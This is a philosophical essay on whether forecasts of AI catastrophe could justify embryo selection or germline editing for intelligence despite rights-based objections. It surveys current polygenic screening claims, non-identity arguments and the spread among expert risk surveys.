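# Whether uncertain AI catastrophe probabilities can override rights-based objections to reproductive enhancement

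## The argument from AI catastrophe and the rights in its way

Reproductive enhancement means choosing or changing a future child's genes to raise a trait, such as intelligence, above the level otherwise expected. It has two main forms. In embryo selection, people who conceive through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) test several embryos and implant the one with the genetic scores they prefer, which determines which child is born. In germline editing, a laboratory changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the resulting child can pass the change on. Most debate over these techniques has concerned disease, family life and equality. A newer argument for them comes from people who expect an AI catastrophe, meaning that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. They hope that a generation of far more intelligent people could find a way to prevent it.

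Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out that expectation in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They make the case for enhancement in the book's online supplement, on a page titled *Why would making humans smarter help?* They start from the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI that is far more capable than people but whose goals remain compatible with human survival. They think the problem is solvable in principle but beyond today's researchers, who cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right. They argue that handing the problem to an AI would not help, because an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. In their view, people one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice their own errors well enough to succeed, and would still have ordinary human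 motives. A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that smarter people might also write better treaties, and that faster human science would weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman AI.

The supplement discusses ethics only briefly. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineering a team of geniuses raises practical and ethical issues, but say that these must be weighed against letting superintelligence kill everyone, "if no other solutions seem similarly promising". They add that modest enhancement does not seem particularly drastic.

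They hedge the proposal more than that passage suggests. They say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, disclaim expertise in the biology, and recommend that humanity also look into several other paths. They also want frontier AI development halted first. Enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on alignment, so the plan cannot run alongside an AI race and would not prevent a catastrophe in 2028 or 2032. The supplement does not propose compulsion, and they are content to postpone the dispute over whether enhancement should be "illegal or subsidized" until the immediate danger has passed.

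Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who spent seven years at the same institute, founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to build a case for editing embryos. According to Mother Jones (2026), he puts the odds of AI turning on humanity at around 20 per cent by 2050, which would leave time for children to grow up. In his blog post *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he argues that greater human intelligence would on balance lower the risk, though he grants that some of the additional highly intelligent people would build the dangerous systems.

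### What enhancement can do now

Companies already sell embryo selection for intelligence. Live Science (2026) lists four that offer polygenic embryo selection, Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus, although Mother Jones reports that Orchid does not screen for IQ. A polygenic score adds up thousands of small statistical associations between DNA variants and a trait. For example, a single variant associated with greater height typically accounts for 0.1 to 1 millimetre (Porneso, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, 2026). *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) gives prices of $2,500 per embryo at Orchid, on top of an IVF cycle that starts at around $15,000, and about $40,000 for a Nucleus plan that includes the IVF.

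The boldest recent claim comes from Nucleus, a New York company that launched its embryo service in June 2025 and new prediction models in September 2026. Headlines have put the figure at 14 IQ points. That number is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, and parents who did no testing would not on average have implanted the lowest. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports the company's own estimate of the advantage over an average embryo as about 7.2 points. An outside analysis cited by Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, puts it closer to 5. A Herasight scientist has claimed up to 9 points for that company's customers, as Fechtel (2026) notes in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*

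The expected IQ gain from embryo selection grows more and more slowly as the number of embryos rises. If predicted IQ among one couple's embryos has a standard deviation of σ points, the expected gain from choosing the best of *n* embryos is *i*(*n*) × σ, where *i*(*n*) is the average position of the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve. For ten embryos, *i* is 1.54. The lowest embryo is expected to fall equally far below the average, so the gap between highest and lowest is 3.08σ, and a gap of 14.3 points implies a σ of about 4.65. With that σ, the gain is about 5.4 points for five embryos, 12 for a hundred and 15 for a thousand. Fifteen points separates an average person from someone at roughly the 84th percentile. Selection of this kind will not produce anyone beyond Einstein's level unless the parents are already close to it.

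Those gains also assume that the model is right. Nucleus tested it on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large research database, where it explained about 19 per cent of the cognitive differences. Testing on siblings is the appropriate check because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes, scores can pick up the advantages of well-off families along with the effects of genes. But nobody has followed children born after such selection to see how they turned out.

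Independent scientists are mostly unimpressed. A 2019 paper in *Cell* put the average gain from screening five embryos at 2.5 IQ points, and the York psychologist Sophie von Stumm told Mother Jones that "we're talking about a very minimal gain". The 2019 team also tested height predictions on 28 real families. The child with the highest predicted height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*. Porneso says that the scores explain 10 per cent of trait differences on average, work worse for people without European ancestry, and can fail when the environment changes. Ranking needs at least five embryos to be useful, so it poorly suits the infertile couples who are IVF's usual patients. Still, the field has split, because respected geneticists now work for some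 of the companies and the gains claimed for newer models are much larger than the 2019 estimate.

The professional bodies have been firmer. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), which represents US fertility doctors, published an ethics opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)*, that advises clinics not to offer polygenic screening even for disease and places selection for intelligence outside reproductive medicine. According to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026), the US advertising industry's self-regulator found in September 2026 that Nucleus had overstated how accurately it predicts IQ and other traits, and the company will appeal.

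Gains on the scale that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind would need techniques that no clinic can offer, and embryo editing is one candidate. In June 2026, a team at Columbia University reported that it had edited early human embryos by base editing, a newer method, with far less chromosome damage than earlier experiments had caused. Its leader, Dieter Egli, says the technique is not ready for reproductive use, D'Agostino reports. Raising intelligence would also be harder than the best-known recent success of gene editing, the 2025 treatment of an infant named KJ Muldoon, which corrected a single well-understood gene in his liver cells. It would mean altering dozens to thousands of sites whose other effects are largely unknown, in cells that go on to form the whole body. Mother Jones lists Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and China among the jurisdictions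 that prohibit embryo editing for reproduction.

The other candidate is in vitro gametogenesis, which would grow eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells, supplying hundreds or thousands of embryos. Herasight's communications director, Jonathan Anomaly, treats it as a priority for that reason, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. By the arithmetic above, adding embryos alone soon brings small returns, so *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* also points to iterated embryo selection, a proposal to make eggs and sperm from the best embryos and repeat the selection over several generations in the laboratory. The service parents can buy today and the technology the AI argument requires are therefore very different, and an ethical judgment about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

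### Who might hold a right against it

A rights-based objection holds that an act wrongs someone by violating their rights, however good its effects. It matters whose rights are violated, because people can waive their own rights but usually not other people's.

The rights at stake are most obviously the child's. ASRM worries that parents who know an embryo's scores may push the child towards some activities and away from others, against the child's own wishes, and so narrow what its opinion calls "an open future". The child also faces bodily risks. One gene often influences several traits, so choosing for one trait may change another unnoticed, and an editing error would be heritable. The child cannot consent to any of this. But in the case of selection, that child would not otherwise have existed, so it is hard to say what the child could complain of.

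Parents also have claims, and the woman has claims of her own because she takes the hormones, undergoes egg retrieval and carries the pregnancy. Seeking a higher embryo score can mean more rounds of hormones and retrieval. ASRM also warns that if a clinic presents an embryo ranking as advice, it can undermine the freedom to choose that the test supposedly serves. Fechtel describes a more diffuse pressure, in which parents who would rather not test begin to wonder whether they are failing their children. A couple who freely choose enhancement waive their own objection, but the child's objection remains.

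The public is the least familiar of the possible right-holders. UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome calls the genome, "in a symbolic sense", the heritage of humanity, and some lawyers and philosophers infer that no family may alter it on its own authority. This objection applies mainly to germline editing, because selection only picks among genetic combinations the parents could have produced anyway. ASRM raises a related worry that screening for disease may narrow genetic diversity and contribute to discrimination against people with disabilities. If the public does hold such a right, no couple can waive it, and it is unclear who could, since a legislature might represent living people but could hardly represent later generations.

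Rights can also count in favour of enhancement. A ban stops parents from making the kind of reproductive decision that liberal states usually leave to them. ACMG, the professional body of US medical geneticists, observed in its statement on polygenic testing that opinion papers had focused on "the right of individuals to all information available to them". ASRM says that doctors should respect a patient's choice about the test, but denies that autonomy alone can justify selling an unproven one. Benson-Tilsen defends a broader principle of genomic liberty. For anyone who accepts such a right, the burden of justification falls on the ban, and the case for lifting it does not depend on any forecast about AI.

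### Permit, promote, compel

The AI argument could support three levels of policy, and how much the forecast must justify depends on which one a state proposes.

Permitting enhancement means lifting a ban on it. American parents can already buy embryo selection for intelligence, so the open question in the United States is whether to permit gene editing. Lifting a ban restores a liberty to parents who want enhancement and leaves others free to decline. The rights at risk are the child's and, if the changes are heritable, any right the public has in the genome.

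Promoting enhancement means funding or encouraging its use. Israel already does this for disease, according to Mother Jones. The state covers fertility treatment and genetic tests until a couple has had two children, chiefly to guard against Tay-Sachs, a fatal inherited disorder. A state could offer the same subsidy for intelligence. Parents would be free to decline it, but the state would be using public money to endorse some embryos over others, which bears on the equal standing of citizens who lack the favoured trait. The pressure on reluctant parents would also grow with each family that accepted.

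Requiring enhancement would interfere with a woman's control over her own body and with both parents' freedom to decide whether and how to have children. Permitting enhancement leaves these rights intact. Compulsion would also invalidate the waiver, because consent requires the ability to refuse.

### The moral terms

A constraint is a moral rule that forbids a kind of act even when doing it would produce more good. If there is a constraint against operating on people without their consent, a surgeon may not operate on one patient without consent even to prevent two others from being operated on without theirs.

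Absolutism is the view that breaking certain constraints is never permissible, whatever the consequences. For an absolutist about a particular right, the probability of AI catastrophe is irrelevant, because even a guaranteed catastrophe would not make it permissible to violate that right.

Threshold deontologists hold that moral constraints bind unless breaking them would avert a large enough harm. They seldom say where the threshold lies, and the usual examples stipulate that the harm is certain. If the harm is only forecast, they must also decide whether a 1 per cent chance of losing eight billion lives counts as 80 million deaths, as fewer, or as nothing until the chance is higher.

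Someone infringes a right by acting against it, and violates it only if the infringement is unjustified. Someone who smashes a car window to reach a suffocating infant infringes the owner's property right but does not violate it, and may still owe the owner a new window. Likewise, if a state could justify infringing a child's rights through enhancement, it might still owe the child compensation.

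### The override argument

With these terms in place one can state the argument exactly. The override argument claims that the chance of averting AI catastrophe justifies reproductive enhancement despite rights-based objections. It needs four premises:

1. An AI catastrophe is likely enough to count as a serious danger.
2. Reproductive enhancement would lower the chance of it.
3. No measure that intrudes less on rights would do the job as well.
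4. The reduction in danger is large enough to defeat the right that stands in the way.

The first two premises are easy to confuse. A 50 per cent chance of catastrophe doesn't show that enhancement would help, because the children might arrive too late, gain too few IQ points to matter, or join the companies building the AI. The right must be weighed against the difference enhancement makes to the risk, which may be tiny even when the danger is great. Yudkowsky and Soares include the third premise as a condition about other promising solutions. Their demand for a halt to AI development makes this premise pressing, because a lasting halt might be less intrusive than enhancement.

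The fourth premise is a moral one, and how hard it is to defend depends on the policy. If enhancement wrongs nobody, permitting it overrides no one's rights. If it wrongs the child or the public, permitting it must meet the threshold for overriding their rights. Compelling it must also meet the threshold for overriding a woman's control of her body, which most threshold deontologists would set very high. Yet the four premises don't limit the argument to the milder policies, so a large enough reduction in danger would, by the same reasoning, justify the harsher ones.

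The following cases test the premises in turn. They begin with the right assumed in the fourth premise, because there is no right to override unless selecting or editing a child for intelligence wrongs someone.

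## Whether a child selected or edited for intelligence has been wronged

Imagine the same couple in two scenarios. In the first, IVF gives them ten embryos, they implant the one with the highest predicted intelligence, and their daughter Nora is born. In the second, they have a single embryo, a laboratory edits it to raise its predicted intelligence, and their son Theo is born. Both children grow up clever, but both also develop bipolar disorder, which gives each of them something definite to complain about. Suppose, too, that the genetic variants their parents wanted helped cause the illness.

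McMahan and Savulescu (2023), in *Reasons and Reproduction*, discuss a similar pair of cases in which the desired trait is artistic creativity. They assume a genetic link between creativity and bipolar disorder for the sake of argument, since researchers have not studied it much. They conclude that only the edited child can complain that his parents made his life worse, even though both children have the same illness from the same genes.

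### Nora and the non-identity problem

Nora's natural complaint is that her parents' choice made her ill. But if they had chosen differently, they would have implanted another embryo and had a different child, not a healthy Nora. This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It also arises outside fertility clinics, because each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so a couple who conceive a month later very probably have a different child. In one of Parfit's examples, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a baby and gives it a bad start in life. It seems obvious that she should have waited for her child's sake, but then that child would never have existed.

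The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Nonidentity Problem* presents the puzzle as a clash between three plausible claims:

1. An act is wrong only if it is bad for someone.
2. Giving a person a flawed life that is still worth living is not bad for that person, if the alternative was that he or she never existed.
3. Some acts of this kind, such as the girl's, are wrong.

Philosophers most often give up the first claim, that a choice is wrong only if it is worse for someone. They say a choice can be wrong because it produces a worse-off person when a better-off one could have lived instead. Parfit called the reason against such a choice impersonal, and McMahan and Savulescu describe the wrong as victimless. If Nora's parents did anything wrong, it was probably of this sort. Such a wrong may still be serious, but it does not violate anyone's rights.

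If Nora's parents had skipped the test and picked an embryo at random, nine times in ten they would have had a different child. The tenth time they would have had Nora, with the same genes and the same risk of illness. Freezing her embryo and using it years later would not have removed the variants either. In none of these cases would Nora have existed without them. The same reasoning weakens Nucleus's sales pitch, because the IQ points it advertises are a difference between two possible children, and selection did not make Nora any cleverer than she would otherwise have been.

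The argument assumes that Nora's life is worth living, since many philosophers accept that bringing someone into a life of constant misery harms them. It also assumes that an early embryo is not yet a person. If it is, the embryos that the clinic discards may have a grievance, but so may those discarded in ordinary IVF.

The argument also applies only to the choice of embryo. If Nora's parents later force her into mathematics because they paid for a mathematician, they wrong a girl who exists and could have had a freer childhood. Part of ASRM's worry about parents who know the scores is that they might treat their children this way, but parents can avoid doing so without giving up selection.

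### Theo and the edited embryo

Theo's parents had one embryo and edited it. If the same person would have developed without the edit, the edit was identity-preserving, and Theo can compare his life with the one he would have had. Embryo selection is identity-affecting because it determines which person exists.

Some edits plainly do not change who is born. Douglas and Devolder (2021), in *Gene Editing, Identity and Benefit*, imagine altering a gene in an egg so that the resulting person feels a tingling in one finger for five minutes at age 70. It would be strange to say that this replaces one person with another. They find it plausible that larger changes also preserve identity. If doctors gave an early embryo a drug that blocked a gene for childhood heart disease, most people would say they had spared a child the disease, and editing the gene would have the same effect. At the other extreme,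 *Reproductive genome editing interventions are therapeutic, sometimes* treats swapping an embryo's Y chromosome for an X as an uncontroversial case of replacement.

An edit for intelligence might have to alter many genetic sites, and there is no agreed theory of how many changes make a new person. McMahan and Savulescu admit that they cannot defend a general theory, and ask readers to grant that an edit causing only deafness would preserve identity. It seems reasonable to grant the same for an edit that made Theo moderately cleverer. An edit radical enough to make someone cleverer than Einstein is harder to judge.

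In the one real case so far, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the embryos that became the twins known as Lulu and Nana to try to make them immune to HIV. According to *He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment and the non-identity problem*, the edit was incomplete in at least one of the girls, and lacking a working version of CCR5, the gene He targeted, can raise the risk of West Nile infection and severe flu. The paper treats changing an existing embryo's genes for the worse as harm to the child, much like injuring her soon after birth.

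The size of an acceptable risk depends on what the edit is for. McMahan and Savulescu cite an estimate that puts quality of life with moderately severe cystic fibrosis at about 0.8, where 1 is normal. On one reading, this means people would accept a 20 per cent chance of death in exchange for a cure. They doubt that editing is that risky, so an edit to prevent cystic fibrosis may be a reasonable gamble on the child's behalf. Theo's embryo had no disease to prevent. To give him a higher IQ, his parents risked injuring a child who would probably have been healthy.

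### Does editing also change who is born?

Sparrow (2021), in *Human germline genome editing*, argues that, at least for the foreseeable future, clinics will edit several embryos, test them and implant the best, rather than edit in the way Theo's story assumes. Editing will therefore include selection. Editing tools often miss some cells, which leaves an embryo that is a mosaic of edited and unedited cells. A clinic can test only the few cells it removes and cannot know which tissues the others will form. It must also check for unintended changes to the DNA. Editing sperm or eggs would avoid the mosaics, but checking a sperm or egg destroys it, so clinics would still have to make several embryos and choose among them.

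Sparrow adds that couples who want a cleverer child, in particular, will usually decide on editing before they have any embryos. If they had decided against it, they would have conceived at another time and probably in another way, and a different child would have been born. He concludes that editing will almost always be identity-affecting, and so will neither harm nor benefit the child on the standard account.

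Douglas and Devolder had asked what the parents would have done without the edit. Their fictional couple, Lesley and Lex, have one embryo with cystic fibrosis, edit it, and have a healthy son called Larry. If they had cancelled the procedure, they would probably have discarded the embryo and tried for a healthy child in some other way, and Larry would not have existed. The edit may therefore not have benefited him, even though it seems to have cured him. If the embryo had instead carried Gilbert's syndrome, a mild liver condition that usually causes no symptoms, they would probably have implanted it anyway. This leads to the odd result that the more serious the disease, the less likely editing is to benefit the child.

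Douglas and Devolder were writing about disease, but by their test the edit clearly affected Theo himself. His embryo was healthy and his parents had no other, so they would very likely have implanted it unedited if the edit had not gone ahead. By this test, enhancing a healthy embryo is one of the clearest cases in which editing affects a particular child. Sparrow reaches the opposite answer because he asks about an earlier decision. His analysis fits a fertile couple who go to a clinic only for the editing, whereas Theo's case is like that of a couple already in IVF for infertility.

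McMahan and Savulescu think that both tests put too much weight on what the parents would have done. The child's complaint is that the parents could have implanted the embryo unedited, and in McMahan and Savulescu's example the child says "I could have lived without this burden". Douglas and Devolder discuss a case that supports this reply. Bob punches Frank, but would otherwise have set him on fire. By the usual comparison, the punch left Frank better off, but hardly anyone believes that it did him a favour. Douglas and Devolder call this a hard problem. They try three amended definitions of benefit and find that many edited children would still not count as having benefited. However, they are questioning the claim that successful editing helps the child, which is easier to doubt than the claim that a botched edit hurts him.

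McMahan and Savulescu have the better argument about the botched edit. Theo's embryo already existed when the technician began work, and the couple could have left it alone. His complaint is about the edit, so it doesn't matter why his parents had come to the clinic. The dispute continues in McGee and Prince (2025), *Is germline genome-editing person-affecting or identity-affecting, and does it matter?*

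The reply does not work for every technique. If a laboratory edits stem cells, grows sperm and eggs from them and then makes embryos, there was never an unedited embryo that could have become the same child. That child is in Nora's position, as is a child of iterated embryo selection. These are the methods that might produce gains as large as the AI argument requires, so a complaint of ordinary harm is weakest against the techniques that would enhance children most.

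### Complaints that do not need a worse-off child

Some philosophers think that Nora could have a complaint even though she is no worse off. In James Woodward's example, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life but still violated his right against racial discrimination. The same reasoning applies to Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who take $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child would not exist without the contract, but everyone has a right not to be born a slave.

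Woodward shows that a right can be violated without net harm, but not that Nora has a right against selection, and it is difficult to say what that right would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Velleman's suggestion that children have a right to be born into "good enough circumstances". High intelligence does not put a child below that standard, though a severe illness might. If a government bred children to work on AI safety and forced them to do it, Woodward's argument would fully apply, but the wrong would be the forced labour, which would be just as bad if the children were of average intelligence.

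Parfit doubted that a right of this kind matters when its holder is glad of the act that violated it. We assume that an unconscious patient who needs heart surgery would consent to it, and he thought we might treat a child who is glad to be alive similarly. Velleman answers that being glad to exist does not waive the right. Another objection concerns an enslaved couple who cannot escape. Any child they have will be born a slave, but few people would say that they wrong the child by having it. Appeals to rights held from birth therefore seem to require an account of who is responsible for the bad conditions. A couple who chose Nora's embryo after being warned of its risks are more responsible than the enslaved parents, but less responsible than the couple who sold their child.

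Seana Shiffrin rejects the view that an act harms people only if it leaves them worse off overall, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, 'Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm'*. She defines harms as conditions, such as pain or injury, that set a person's circumstances against their will. In her central example, a rich man gives away gold bricks by dropping them from a balloon, and one breaks a stranger's arm. The stranger may be better off overall but can still demand compensation. A rescuer who breaks a drowning man's arm while pulling him out owes nothing, because he caused a smaller harm to prevent a larger one. Shiffrin argues that it is generally permissible to harm people without their consent to save them from something worse, but generally impermissible to do so just to give them a benefit.

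This principle would give Nora a claim, but it would give everyone else one too. Every child suffers something, and none consented to being born, so Shiffrin accepts that all parents impose burdens for which they may be liable. Selection for intelligence is no worse in this respect than ordinary conception, unless it brings extra illness. Some readers will doubt the premises because the conclusion is so broad. Shiffrin's distinction counts more strongly against Theo's parents, who risked injuring him to provide a pure benefit. She would not let the benefit cancel the injury. A defender of the override argument could answer that the edit was meant to save Theo from something worse, since an AI catastrophe would kill him as well. But editing one boy barely changes his own chance of surviving, so nearly all the justification would have to come from what he might do for other people.

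Joel Feinberg's right to an open future protects the adult the child will become. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that Feinberg divided children's rights into rights to care and protection, which they need now, and rights that adults hold in trust until the child can use them. Cutting off a baby's legs violates its right to walk later, even though it cannot walk yet. Higher intelligence would usually open up a child's future, because a person who learns easily can enter more occupations and still decline them. An edit that gave a child mathematical talent but took away an ordinary social life would violate Feinberg's principle, as would parents who left a gifted child no choice of career. The principle gives no reason to object to intelligence itself. It is also harder to apply to selection, because Nora never had a more open future to lose.

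Millum argues in *No right to an open future* that there is no compelling case for a distinct right to an open future, and that the sound claims attributed to it rest on the child's interests or on other rights. If Millum is correct, Theo loses little, because he can complain of a bodily injury without mentioning his future options.

Jürgen Habermas comes closest to condemning raised intelligence as such. *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?* describes him as opposing both selection and enhancement for non-medical purposes in *The Future of Human Nature*, because they undermine autonomy. In a passage quoted in New Humanist's *getting better all the time*, he says that such interventions tie people to the intentions of others, which they may reject but cannot reverse, so that they can no longer see themselves as "the undivided author" of their own lives. Levy's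 review of the book reports that Habermas would allow only interventions that prevent very serious congenital defects.

Habermas's complaint concerns the relationship between children and the people who designed them. The non-identity problem does not defeat it, because that relationship can be bad even if the children would not otherwise exist. New Humanist gives the usual reply that everyone inherits a body and a world shaped by other people's earlier decisions. Critics also accuse Habermas of assuming that genes determine a person's life. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, says that this misreads him, because his argument does not depend on how strongly genes influence development.

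Even on that more generous reading, it is hard to show from Habermas's argument that Nora's parents violated a right. She can use her intelligence for ends they never imagined, or for none. Some of what troubles Habermas also depends on what she learns and how her parents behave. A girl who hears at 15 that her parents picked the embryo with the best score may not mind. If she hears that they had her so that she could help save humanity from AI, she has been given a purpose before she could choose one, and she may feel that refusing it would be a betrayal. The AI argument therefore strengthens Habermas's objection, because parents who act on it impose the kind of outside intention he feared. Parents and governments could avoid much of this by asking nothing of the child, but the argument for enhancement depends on some of the children volunteering to help.

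### Savulescu's duty to select

Julian Savulescu holds nearly the opposite view. According to his 2001 principle of procreative beneficence, parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. If higher intelligence tends to make life go better, Nora's parents did what they should have. But the principle concerns the child's own life, so it would not support choosing an embryo because the resulting person might be useful to everyone else. It might also count against choosing Nora's embryo, which had a known risk of bipolar disorder.

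Sparrow objects that in an unjust society, the child with the best prospects may be the one its prejudices favour, so parents who followed the principle of procreative beneficence in a racist or sexist country would become complicit in the injustice. He also objects that editing could lead to compulsion. Parents who decline to select make no child worse off, so a defender of the principle can say that they neglected a moral reason but violated nobody's rights. That defence fails if editing benefits a particular child, because parents who refused a safe and useful edit would leave that child worse off. Sparrow expects that lawmakers would be tempted to treat such a refusal as something like child abuse.

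The assumption that gives Theo a complaint about a bad edit could also give another boy a complaint that his parents refused a good one, though the two complaints need not be equally strong. Most people believe, with Shiffrin, that it is worse to injure someone than to fail to improve his life, and a healthy boy of ordinary intelligence has not been injured. Anyone who wants to permit editing without requiring it needs this distinction.

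### What is left to override

For embryo selection, then, the fourth premise of the override argument has few objections to overcome on the child's behalf. Woodward and Feinberg leave room for a claim if selection produces a bad or narrow life, but they do not identify a right against being chosen for intelligence. Shiffrin's claim applies to every child, selected or not. Habermas's claim is the exception, but it is contested, and whether it applies depends partly on the parents. A couple who select an embryo therefore do not need to appeal to a forecast of catastrophe to excuse their choice, at least where their child is concerned.

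Opponents of selection must base their objection on people other than the child, such as the woman who goes through extra egg retrievals or people with disabilities whose standing may suffer. Darnovsky and Hosman (2017) make this kind of case against editing in *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions*. Besides health risks, they warn of a new eugenics and of worse inequality and discrimination, whose victims would include many people who were not selected or edited. Opponents could also appeal to impersonal reasons, such as the badness of a world that ranks its children. McMahan and Savulescu hold that impersonal reasons about well-being are generally weaker than reasons not to harm a particular person. If that is also true of other impersonal reasons, a smaller reduction in danger would outweigh them.

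Editing is different because Theo has an ordinary claim. Other people altered his body for a benefit he had not asked for, and he has to live with the injury. How much danger would override such a claim is a question for the cases about thresholds. But the claim is stronger when the procedure is riskier, and better techniques would weaken it, which is a strong reason to wait until editing is safer. People who expect an AI catastrophe within a few decades may think there is no time to wait, so the strength of their case depends on how far anyone can trust the forecasts.

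## What expert forecasts of AI catastrophe can justify

Individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from zero to 100 per cent, and even the medians of expert groups range from 0.38 to 25 per cent. Anyone who uses one of these estimates to justify overriding a right has to choose which one, and should be able to defend that choice to the person who holds the right.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known survey in full. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues took part, and 1,321 of them answered a general question about the chance that AI would cause extinction or something comparable. A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records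 at predicting shorter-range political and economic events) and paid them to try to persuade one another.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and forecasters. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The most pessimistic figures come from 59 people who answered a questionnaire in February 2026, before a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk.

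| Group and date | What they forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Panel experts, May–June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
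| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

These groups forecast different events. The tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, but a 2.13 per cent chance, more than five times as high, of causing a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The 2026 panel forecast the second kind of event, which most people would survive, and its definition excludes a permanent loss of control in which few people die. The summit question did not mention AI, so its 25 per cent could include nuclear war. One attendee put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that a disempowered humanity might not have a bad future. The 2023 question comes closest to the kind of AI catastrophe on which the override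 argument depends.

The 2026 panel's two figures are also conditional on the speed of AI progress, but a government needs a single figure. If *r* is the chance of rapid progress and slow progress is the only alternative, the overall risk is roughly 10*r* + 2(1 − *r*) per cent. That gives 4 per cent when *r* is a quarter and 8 per cent when it is three quarters. The panel defines rapid progress as AI that can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. AI has at least improved quickly at software tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in spring 2026 expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

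Who answers also matters. People who attend a summit on existential risk mostly already believe that the risk is serious. Only 15 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, was among those who refused. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions reflected "AI-doomer" thinking. The organisers dispute that the sample was skewed, and say in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate the method. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and that only about a tenth of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, which would be odd if committed pessimists had filled the sample. In the 2022 tournament, 42 per cent of the specialists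 had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

Small changes in wording also change the answers. The 2023 organisers asked another random group a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment resulting from human inability to control AI. This cannot be more likely than AI catastrophe in general, because loss of control is only one possible cause. Yet 51 per cent of respondents gave the narrower event a probability of at least 10 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the broader one, though the gap could be partly due to chance. The effect was larger when the organisers had respondents divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for extremely bad outcomes "(e.g. human extinction)" was 9 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent for the direct question.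 Members of the public are far more suggestible. In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worried them most about AI. It concludes that existential threat was not their main concern. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about something likelier. In 2023, 86 per cent of those surveyed thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

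Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35 per cent wanted slower progress. The samples differ, but opinion has probably shifted. However, wanting to slow down does not imply any particular probability of catastrophe.

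### Median or mean

Even if everyone agreed to rely on the general question in the 2023 survey, the estimated risk would still depend on how one combined the 1,321 answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers ranging from 0 to 70 per cent. Using the mean instead of the median therefore more than triples the estimate.

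A few high answers can raise the mean well above the median. Suppose ten experts answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 74 per cent. The median is 5 and the mean is 16.2, as in the real survey. The two highest answers account for 70 per cent of this invented panel's mean.

The median is the estimate of the researcher in the middle, and it barely moves if somebody answers 100% as a protest. The mean treats every researcher as equally likely to be right. Calculating expected deaths requires something like the mean. If two doctors out of ten thought a drug was likely to kill you, you would not go by the opinion of the middle doctor alone. But equal weighting is a strong assumption, and there is no obvious way to improve on it. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures, which could be because they understood it better or because worried people think about it more.

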